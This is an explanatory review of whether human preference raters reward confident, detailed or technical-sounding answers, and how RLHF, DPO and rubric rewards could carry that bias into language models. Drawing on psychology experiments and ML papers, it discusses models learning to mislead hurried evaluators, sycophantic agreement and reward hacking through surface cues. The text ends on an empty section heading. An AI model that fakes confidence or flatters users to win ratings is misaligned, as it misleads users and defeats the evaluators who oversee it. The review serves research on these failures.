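# Whether human preference ratings reward surface credibility cues in model answers

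## From a rating of two answers to a training signal

Companies train the language models behind chat assistants in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then to imitate examples of good answers. It is then trained by reward, which means that it writes answers, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code, but it cannot easily score advice or an explanation. Scores for those have long relied on people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a predictor to people's choices, then train the language model to score well on the predictor. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

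The people who choose between answers, called raters, may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users. They often cannot check what they read, so they may judge an answer by whether it sounds confident, gives exact figures, uses technical terms or admits doubt. A language model can do all of these things without being right. Researchers have therefore asked whether these signs sway raters, whether the predictor trained on raters' choices learns to favor the same signs, and whether training then pushes the language model to produce more of them. Evidence that the signs sway raters does not settle the other two questions.

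### Where the ratings come from

Paid annotation is the most controlled source of preference ratings. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the one they prefer, usually under time pressure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the ways Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acquires data.

Time limits affect how people rate answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten minutes to judge a computer program. In a pilot, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The program evaluators were students with Python experience who earned more for correct verdicts, but their verdicts correlated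 more strongly with a shortcut, whether the program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests (0.59), than with whether it was correct (0.49).

Public voting sites are less controlled. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two models and indicates which is better. Visitors presumably ask many questions they could not answer themselves.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes feedback that ChatGPT users give with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each rating applies to a single answer, without comparing it to another. The company has used this feedback to test new versions and, in one update, as a reward in training. OpenAI also runs trials in which users choose between two answers side by side.

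### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet something a model can train on, because training needs a number for any answer, including answers that nobody has rated. The reward model supplies it. This is a second neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for a prompt x and two answers y and y′:

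$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting infers the scores from raters' choices by adjusting the network to make those choices as probable as possible. If 70 raters in 100 prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

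The formula uses only which answer won, not why. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same set of choices equally well, however large the set. If the winning answers tend to be both accurate and confident, a function that rewards accuracy and one that rewards confidence may fit the choices about equally well.

### Training against the score

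The language model in training goes by the name of policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Developers adjust it to earn a high average score while charging it for straying from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the starting model uses two wordings of an answer equally often and the reward model scores the first 0.85 points higher, the trained model uses the first wording 70% of the time with β at 1 and 84% of the time with β at 0.5. In this way, a modest preference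 among raters can become a stronger one in the model.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is what developers want; the verdict of a hurried human; and the reward model's prediction of that verdict. Training directly increases only the third. Any habit that makes the human's verdict differ from correctness can carry over into the reward model's prediction.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The ideal solution above gives the best policy for a given reward, and DPO inverts it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so that term cancels, and developers can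 fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. The raters' habits still influence the model. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings of long-windedness in models trained with either method.

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws N answers to one prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Only the ranking matters, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. In the training objective above, the same multiplication has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth.

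### Credibility cues

A credibility cue is a feature of an answer's presentation that readers take as a sign of honesty or knowledge. Its cue validity is how well it predicts that the answer is correct. For example, exact figures have validity only if answers that contain them are right more often than answers that don't.

People believe a speaker when they judge that the speaker is both competent and sincere. Exact figures, technical words and citations are cues to competence. Admitting doubt or an earlier mistake is mainly a cue to sincerity, and it can make the speaker seem less competent. A confident tone can be a cue to both, since the speaker seems to know the subject and have nothing to hide.

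One example question is "Which planet in the solar system is the hottest?" The answer is Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat. Many people guess Mercury, which is closer to the Sun.

| Version | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Venus." | "Mercury." |
| Confident | "It is Venus, without any doubt." | "It is Mercury, without any doubt." |
| Hedged | "I think it is Venus." | "I think it is Mercury." |
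| Exact figure | "Venus, which averages 464 °C." | "Mercury, which reaches 430 °C." |
| Technical words | "Venus, owing to radiative forcing by its carbon dioxide atmosphere." | "Mercury, owing to peak solar irradiance at perihelion." |
| Citation | "Venus, according to NASA's planetary fact sheet." | "Mercury, according to NASA's planetary fact sheet." |
| Agreement | "You're right, it is Venus." | "You're right, it is Mercury." |

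In the last row, the user has already named the planet. Agreement fits the definition a little awkwardly, because it depends on the reader as well as the wording. But a user who feels sure about Mercury will probably take "You're right" as a sign that the model knows astronomy.

The answer with the exact figure is wrong even though the figure is correct. Mercury's day side does reach about 430 °C, so checking the number would confirm it.

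### When a preference for a cue is a bias

Raters who prefer "Venus, which averages 464 °C" to "Venus" may have good reason to. The longer answer contains one more fact, and a model that gets the temperature right has probably got the planet right too. Confident answers may also be better, if the model uses confident wording mostly when it is right. So a raw count showing that raters prefer confident or detailed answers is weak evidence that the wording misled them.

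One way to isolate the effect of a cue is to compare answers with the same substance. "Venus." and "It is Venus, without any doubt." make the same claim, so a preference for the second is a preference for its tone. Researchers call two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature a counterfactual pair. The confident and hedged rows give fairly clean pairs, but the rows with figures and technical words do not, because those cues also add content.

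The other way is to compare how strongly the cue sways raters with how well it predicts correctness. Say that answers with exact figures are right 75% of the time and answers without them 65%, and that a rater compares one of each but cannot check either. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the one with the figures about 62% of the time. If raters pick that one 85% of the time, they give the cue too much weight, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.7 points where the evidence supports about 0.5. Even sensible raters can produce this effect, because someone who wants to be right as often as possible, and has nothing else to go on, should pick the answer with figures every time. The Bradley-Terry fit then treats their unanimous vote as an enormous difference in quality.

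Lamparth and colleagues give a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious if the expected true quality of the answer does not change with it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. They define this relative to a particular set of answers, and cue validity should be defined that way too. Exact figures may predict correctness well in the answers that raters saw, but they no longer predict it once a model has learned to put a figure in every answer.

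### What makes a cue exploitable

Rater bias in the data can be harmless. Training can exploit a cue only if three conditions all hold.

1. The cue moves ratings at equal substance.
2. The model can produce the cue more cheaply than it can produce a correct answer.
3. Training pressure reaches the cue.

The second is easy to overlook. A model can add "without any doubt" to its answer whether it names Mercury or Venus, but naming the right planet takes knowledge that the model may lack. How easy a cue is to fake also depends on what raters check. An invented citation carries no penalty if nobody looks it up, but a large one if the training system fetches the source and compares it with the claim.

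The third condition can fail if the reward model hasn't learned the raters' habit, if another part of the reward cancels it, or if the starting model's answers vary too little for training to have much effect. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this last point for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. They show that the change from training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers with the feature. If the model words half its answers confidently, this factor is 0.25. If it words only one in a hundred that way, the factor is about 0.01, and confident wording will spread slowly at first even if the reward model rewards it.

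Shapira and colleagues also distinguish rewards from a program that checks the answer from rewards based on preferences. If a program's reward favours an irrelevant feature, the checker has a fault that someone can repair, whereas the same bias in a preference-based reward reflects the people who gave the preferences.

### What laboratories train on in 2026

How far the third condition holds today depends on how much of the reward still comes from human choices. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two other kinds of reward training. Verifiable rewards are used for mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the result with a known solution. Rubric rewards are used for open-ended tasks. Someone writes a list of explicit criteria, and an LLM judge (a language model that assesses answers in place of a person) checks the answer against each one.

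*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for the second kind, in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. For example, a rubric for the Venus question might have two items, "names the right planet" at weight 3 and "supports the answer with a figure" at weight 1. The answer "Venus." would earn 0.75, and "Mercury, which reaches 430 °C" would earn 0.25, all of it for including a figure. This rubric gives correctness the most weight, which is an improvement on an unexplained vote, but whoever wrote the second item explicitly assigned a reward to a credibility cue.

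*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, says that its developers dropped the conventional reward model. They use rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, they use rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. The same network serves as both judge and policy, and the developers say it needs only a minimal set of human annotations. They describe its scoring as highly robust, but one would have to test whether a confident tone can sway this kind of judge.

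*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, combines rule-based rewards, generative reward models and outcome reward models. The paper describes outcome models as efficient but easier to game, because the policy can exploit "superficial patterns" without getting better at the task. It describes generative models as more resistant to this but noisier in their scores. The developers also use answers written by human experts as examples of style. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from another Chinese company, StepFun, relies mainly on pairwise comparison for tasks without a checkable answer. A generative reward model, trained on curated preference pairs, compares each answer with a fixed reference, and the system converts the result into a Bradley-Terry win rate. When the generative reward model is itself being trained, another model reduces its reward if it reaches the right preference through flawed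 reasoning.

The American laboratories disclose less. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it trains on many reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the result. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that at the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of the company's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data. The company now also trains on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on a more varied set of situations. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, still lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. It also says that chats users report through the thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training.

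AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of that summary, faults Anthropic's summaries for describing training data only at a high level. The problem is common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four Chinese model families and notes that developers often document such practices only in part. Outsiders can see that human choices still contribute to the reward at some laboratories, but they can hardly quantify that contribution.

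## How listeners judge honesty and knowledge from the way people speak

Raters judge a model's answers using habits they formed by listening to people. Psychologists studied those habits for decades before chat assistants existed, usually with a witness or an adviser as the speaker. In an experiment, they can vary how a speaker sounds separately from whether the speaker is right, which is rarely possible in ordinary conversation.

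### Why listeners rely on cues

People learn most of what they know from others and don't have time to check all of it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch those around them a little, and pay more attention when someone moves oddly.

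A listener can be vigilant about the message, by comparing it with what they already believe, or about the person who said it. Sperber and colleagues think checking the message takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, which makes a conflict easy to notice. Someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice the problem. But a listener who has no relevant beliefs can only judge the speaker, as when someone who knows nothing about planetary atmospheres hears the answer "Mercury".

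A speaker's competence and sincerity can both vary with the topic and the circumstances. An expert on Japanese prints may give good advice about them in general, but not when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov, who showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second or without a time limit. Trustworthiness judgements in the two conditions correlated at 0.73, slightly more than attractiveness judgements did (0.69). A longer look therefore changed the judgements little, but this doesn't show that the first impressions were correct.

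Speakers know what listeners look for, so it is unclear why listeners' impressions of honesty and knowledge should be reliable. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh use the economists' term "cheap talk" for communication that requires nothing of the speaker, cannot be verified by the listener and does not commit the speaker to anything. Saying "It is Venus, without any doubt" takes no more effort than saying "I think it is Venus". A costly signal, by contrast, is hard for an ignorant speaker to send, such as working through a proof in front of an audience.

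Cheap talk can carry a penalty when a speaker's reputation is at stake. Sperber and colleagues point out that someone who keeps dealing with the same people may gain from misleading them now but lose by it later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that sounding certain gains a speaker one unit of extra trust, and that a confident error loses five units if listeners discover it. If listeners discover half of all errors, sounding certain benefits only speakers whose chance of being wrong is below 40%, so a confident tone is informative. If they discover only one error in twenty, the expected loss is never more than a quarter of a unit, so even someone who is guessing benefits from sounding certain, and listeners can learn nothing from the tone.

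### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *The Confidence Heuristic*, Thomas and McFadyen (1995) analysed it as a game between two people who want the same outcome but have different evidence. If each speaks as confidently as their evidence warrants, and they follow whoever sounds surer, they will usually act on the better evidence without having to explain all of it. Neither has a reason to exaggerate, because both lose if they choose badly.

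In *The persuasive power of knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether knowledge leads to confidence and whether confidence leads to persuasion. Earlier experiments had tested only the second link. Pairs of participants with shared interests and money at stake conferred and then tried to identify a target. The results supported both links.

Confidence can also be a valid cue in more serious settings. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when police test an eyewitness properly, a confident first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate, while a hesitant one is error-prone. Confidence is a less dependable sign of accuracy in general. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite studies that found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy, and others that found none. They also note that much of the early research on persuasion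 observed people's natural confidence, so the confident speakers may have known more.

An experimenter can show that confidence persuades without knowledge behind it only by varying confidence independently of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) did this in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, using two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities he gave roughly matched how often he was right. The other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. In all three experiments, college students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

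The students also misjudged what the advisers knew. In the second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed, and in the third it also affected how many correct calls students thought they had made. A call counted as correct if the adviser put a stock's chance of rising on the right side of 50%. If two advisers each get 70 of 100 calls right, but one always claims 70% certainty and the other 95%, they are equally good at picking the direction. A listener who thinks the second made more correct calls has been misled by his confidence. The second adviser also overstates his certainty, which gives him a worse score under a common rule that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.27, where lower is better.

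In the third experiment, people favoured the overconfident adviser more if they scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thought, or on right-wing authoritarianism.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

If reputation keeps speakers honest, listeners should punish confident errors more than hesitant ones. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in two experiments with college students, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do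 with the accident, but it mattered because it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up with two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. They concluded that people assume a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's knowledge until they have evidence of how well the two match. On this account, the confidence heuristic is a reasonable first guess, but it can mislead listeners who never get that evidence.

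Sah and colleagues varied whether participants found out how accurate an adviser had been. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Better guesses improved their chance of winning $100. After each first guess, an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, and the participant could revise the guess. Confident advisers claimed 95% certainty on average and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by two to four ranges, and participants learned the true weight each time.

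Participants then rated their adviser on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. Confidence raised an accurate adviser's average rating from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered an inaccurate one's from 2.84 to 2.23, but accuracy affected ratings much more than confidence did. To measure persuasion, the researchers calculated how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's. Accurate advisers moved them 84% of the way and inaccurate ones 54%, and confidence had no significant effect. Overall, the adviser's tone had little effect when participants had the answers in front of them.

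The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied access to those answers. Some participants learned after every photograph how close the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket, half the maximum they could earn per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Rating of confident and unconfident advisers | Persuasion by confident and unconfident advisers |
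|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 and 3.62 (not significant) | 0.72 and 0.63 (not significant) |
| None | 3.54 and 3.20 | 0.93 and 0.60 |
| For a price | No significant difference | 0.77 and 0.54 |

With free feedback, participants again penalized confident errors, although the averages hide this. Inaccurate advisers scored 2.39 if they were confident and 2.98 if they were not. Without feedback, the penalty disappeared. Participants gave accurate and inaccurate advisers the same score for accuracy, 3.2, so they could tell advisers apart only by their confidence.

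Participants bought feedback on about 22% of the occasions when Sah and colleagues offered it, and 56% never bought any. Those with a confident adviser bought it less often, an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for those with an unconfident adviser. So listeners may be less likely to check a speaker who sounds certain, and may miss errors as a result. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers moved guesses 0.83 of the way toward their advice, and unconfident advisers 0.42. Among buyers, the adviser's confidence made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.68). This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because participants chose whether to buy, and the buyers may already have been more careful people.

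Participants' ratings of their adviser also did not match how closely they followed the advice. Those without feedback rated a confident, accurate adviser at 3.54, while those who could see the results rated the same adviser at 4.41. The group without feedback seemed to have reservations, yet they followed the advice just as closely, moving 0.89 of the way towards it, compared with 0.84 for the group with feedback. Their ratings alone would therefore understate how much the confident tone affected them.

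### Confidence that makes no claim

Being exposed as overconfident does not always hurt a speaker's standing. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) addresses conflicting findings on this point. Studies of witnesses had found that confident errors damaged credibility, but Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that people who acted confident kept their standing in a group even after others saw how poorly they had performed. The witnesses had expressed their confidence in words, whereas the group members had mostly shown it through voice and posture.

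In the first experiment of the 2019 paper, 444 online participants chose between two candidates as a partner for a task with a cash prize. Half read a statement from each candidate. One was confident that he had done better than the vast majority on a practice round, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other half of the participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. In these, the confident candidate spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

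Before the scores came out, 68% of readers and 69% of viewers chose the confident candidate. Afterwards, 60% of readers chose the cautious one, but 67% of viewers still chose the confident one. When Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with 201 people, a different task and exact scores, 64% of readers finally chose the cautious candidate and 66% of viewers the confident one. In a version with female candidates and 311 participants, the effect of the scores again depended on how the candidates expressed confidence.

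Their explanation is plausible deniability. A man's score can disprove his claim that he beat most people, but if he only sprawls across three chairs, he has made no specific claim to disprove. Consistent with this, nonverbal confidence did hurt a candidate when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

The ratings suggest that the cautious candidate matters as much as the confident one. After seeing the candidates' scores, readers lowered their rating of the confident candidate from 4.39 to 2.80 on a six-point scale, and viewers lowered theirs by a similar amount, from 4.12 to 2.82. But readers kept the cautious candidate at 3.19, while viewers lowered him from 3.07 to 2.45. He had correctly told the readers that he probably did badly, and the viewers had heard no such forecast. About two-thirds of the difference between the two groups comes from the cautious candidate,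 so much of what looks like a punishment for boasting is credit for an accurate warning.

A written answer can suggest competence without claiming it, as posture can in person. Suppose the question is which planet is hottest, and the answer wrongly names Mercury instead of Venus. "It is Mercury, without any doubt" looks foolish once the reader learns of the error. "Mercury, which reaches 430 °C" looks less foolish, because the figure is still true. If plausible deniability works in writing as it does in person, an exact figure or an expert turn of phrase may still suggest competence after an error that would discredit an open boast. This is a conjecture, because Tenney and colleagues did not test written style.

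### Exact figures and small details

Listeners seem to take an exact number as a sign of confidence, much as they would the words "I am sure". A speaker who says "464 degrees" instead of "about 450 degrees" leaves almost no room for error, and so seems to have grounds for the figure. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people judged those who gave precise estimates to be more confident than those who gave round ones, and were more inclined to ask them for advice.

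Small details can have a similar effect even when they are irrelevant to the question. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, Bell and Loftus (1989) gave mock jurors summaries of a robbery and murder case in which a witness either recalled trivial details or described the same events in general terms. The details influenced judgements of guilt even when they did not concern the culprit. They had the most effect when an opposing witness admitted that she could not remember them. Jurors apparently reasoned that a witness who noticed small things must have been paying attention and therefore also saw the culprit clearly.

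Jurors can be wrong to trust a witness more for remembering details of the scene, though the inference is natural. In a 1981 study, Wells and Leippe staged thefts and found that witnesses who remembered more about the surroundings were, if anything, worse at identifying the thief, because attention to the room took attention away from the thief's face. In those conditions, a juror would have done better to ignore how much detail a witness remembered.

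### Technical language

Technical content can impress readers even when it explains nothing. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant remarks about the brain to half of them. The bad explanations in effect restated the finding. Ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the brain remarks, especially the bad ones, but neuroscience experts did not. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) reproduced the basic effect and found that adding pictures of brains did not increase it.

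Mathematics can work in the same way. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research abstracts. He had added a sentence to one of them, with an equation from an unrelated paper. Readers from the humanities and social sciences tended to rate an abstract higher when it included the meaningless equation, but readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. As with neuroscience, the addition impressed the people least able to see that it was irrelevant, even though they were all highly educated.

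Difficult language can make a writer seem less intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced simple words in graduate school application essays with longer ones from a thesaurus, and readers became less willing to admit the applicant. Swapping words mechanically can produce clumsy prose, which might explain the result, so he also compared existing translations of Descartes and simplified the wording of a dissertation abstract. In both cases, readers thought the writer of the simpler text was more intelligent. He attributed this to fluency, the ease with which people take in what they read.

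These findings fit together if technical language has two separate effects, seeming to add a reason and making the text harder to read. A remark about the frontal lobes looks like an extra reason, and a reader who can't assess it may give the writer credit for it. Writing "utilize" instead of "use" adds no reason and slows the reader down. This distinction is an interpretation, since none of these studies tested the two effects against each other in the same text. If it is right, "radiative forcing" should help the answer about Venus with a reader who takes the term for an explanation, but not with one who merely finds it hard to read.

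### Looking honest

Sincerity is harder to judge than competence. Sperber and colleagues review research on lie detection and conclude that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of the experiments found that average accuracy was about 54%, when guessing would give 50%.

People often agree about who looks honest, but looking honest has little to do with being honest. *Sender Demeanor* (Levine, Serota and colleagues, 2011) showed that some speakers seem believable whether or not they are telling the truth. These speakers come across as composed, friendly and engaged, while less believable ones hesitate, fidget and sound unsure. In several experiments, the researchers chose recordings in which demeanour either matched the truth or contradicted it. Viewers did far better than chance when honest-looking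 people told the truth and shifty-looking people lied, and worse than chance when the pairing was reversed. Accuracy near 50% can therefore come from people fairly consistently following a cue that is right about half the time.

Several of the behaviours that Levine lists as making people believable also make them seem confident. A hesitant speaker can therefore seem both uninformed and dishonest. Openly admitting doubt should make a speaker seem more sincere, but the cautious candidate who predicted his own low score benefited only after participants saw that he was right.

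### When the speaker is a model

A rater reading a model's answer is usually in the position of the participants who never learned how their adviser had done. The penalty for confident errors depends on feedback, which the rating process mostly leaves out. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, feedback came immediately after every answer and concerned one adviser whom the participant would hear from again. A rater marks a preference and moves on to another prompt, often without knowing which model wrote the answer. Raters seldom find out if an answer later proves false, and even when they do, their preference is already in the data.

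Raters can look things up, but that takes time, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little of it. In the experiment with lottery tickets, people rarely paid to check, and they paid least often when the adviser sounded sure. This suggests that raters are likely to behave similarly. A confident answer may therefore benefit both because it sounds right and because fewer raters check it.

Paid raters may also have less reason to be vigilant than someone acting on the answer. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues discuss, Gilbert and others showed people invented facts such as "A Monishna is a star", then labelled each one true or false. Participants distracted during the labelling tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people believe first and doubt afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a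 Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. A rater comparing answers to a stranger's question about tax law probably falls between these two cases. Paying raters for correct verdicts would give them more reason to be vigilant, but only if someone knows which verdicts are correct.

Research on people gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be. Between 59% and 71% of participants in Tenney and colleagues' experiments chose the confident candidate before seeing any scores. A Bradley-Terry fit to a 68% preference would put the confident candidate about 0.75 points ahead. That figure is probably too high for model answers, because the candidates differed starkly in confidence and participants knew almost nothing else about them. Two answers to a prompt also differ in content, which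 a rater can at least partly judge. Sah and colleagues' participants, who each rated a single adviser without feedback, rated confident advisers only a third of a point higher.

A model's incentives also differ from a human adviser's. An adviser who bluffs may face the same client again after the client has discovered the error. Training on preference ratings carries no similar risk unless developers add later discoveries to the data. Without that feedback, training resembles the case in the earlier arithmetic where listeners uncover almost no errors, and a speaker benefits from sounding certain whether or not they know the answer.

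## How raters respond to confident and hedged answers

Experiments with human speakers can only suggest how raters respond to a model's confidence. Testing their response directly is harder, because telling a model to sound confident can also change what it claims. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) dealt with this by varying the tone of model answers and then doing their own fact-checking.

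### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues gave five language models from 2023 three kinds of task: summarizing a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. They added an instruction before the prompt to vary assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer is worded. One instruction told the model to answer cautiously, as though it did not know the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively, as though it knew the topic very well. Of two other instructions, one asked for short, simple words and the other for long words and technical terms. A fifth condition had no added instruction. Raters saw the prompt and the answers but not the instruction.

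Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated the resulting 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked errors such as false statements and repetition, and the third scored how assertive and how complex each answer was. Hosking and colleagues kept the groups apart because they had seen one judgement affect another in an earlier round with 900 answers. In that round, they sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked those answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false more often, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

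The authors then checked 300 of the answers for each kind of error. The table gives the share of answers that the raters and the authors each marked as factually wrong, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
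| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the model was given no instruction about tone, crowdworkers flagged errors in about a fifth as many answers as the authors did. They flagged 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the authoritative ones. If they had missed four in five errors in both groups, they would have flagged about 2.6% and 5.2%. From the crowdworkers' marks alone, a reader would conclude that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it more accurate, but the authors' checks point the other way.

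Crowdworkers also overlooked answers that misrepresented the prompt. They flagged this problem in 2.6% of the authoritative answers, while the authors flagged it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Technical language made little difference to how many false statements crowdworkers reported. The authors found fewer errors in the technical answers than in the simple ones, a difference the crowdworkers missed but did not reverse.

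Hosking and colleagues expected people to believe a statement more readily when the writer presents it as fact, and their results fit this. A confident tone may also have discouraged checking, as it seemed to in Sah and colleagues' experiment. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they paid £0.60 for a pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, the worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Someone with so little time has to choose which claims to look up, and a phrase like "I'm not certain" suggests one to check.

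Content probably matters too. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. Even a rater who ignores tone will find it harder to spot one error among ten claims than one among two. But that can't explain why crowdworkers flagged cautious answers more often than ordinary ones, even though the authors found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Some raters must have marked cautious answers as wrong partly because they sounded unsure.

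The sizes of these gaps are less certain than their direction. The authors concede that they are not strictly unbiased judges, and 300 answers across five conditions is only about 60 per condition. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% would then be about eight answers.

### Why quality and assertiveness rise together

Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in quality scores associated with each feature, 46% for assertiveness and 28% for complexity. The shares overlap because raters also found simply worded answers less assertive.

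Neither correlation shows that wording raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may perceive an answer as assertive because it is good. The rating form makes this more likely because its assertiveness scale was labelled "Persuasiveness" and covered both how assertive and how persuasive each answer was. An accurate, well-organised answer is persuasive even in a neutral tone, so part of the 0.68 correlation may arise because both ratings measured quality.

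The hidden instructions give better evidence of cause because the researchers, not the models, chose each answer's tone. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also made the answers less helpful. Models refused 24% of tasks under it, compared with 3.5% under no instruction. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin. Raters would be right to mark that answer down for its content, whatever they thought of its tone.

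There is clearer evidence that the quality scores give too little weight to false statements. Using the earlier round, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misreadings of the prompt lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about false statements than about refusals (0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). False statements take more work to find than refusals, so raters penalize them less.

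### The same answer with different degrees of certainty

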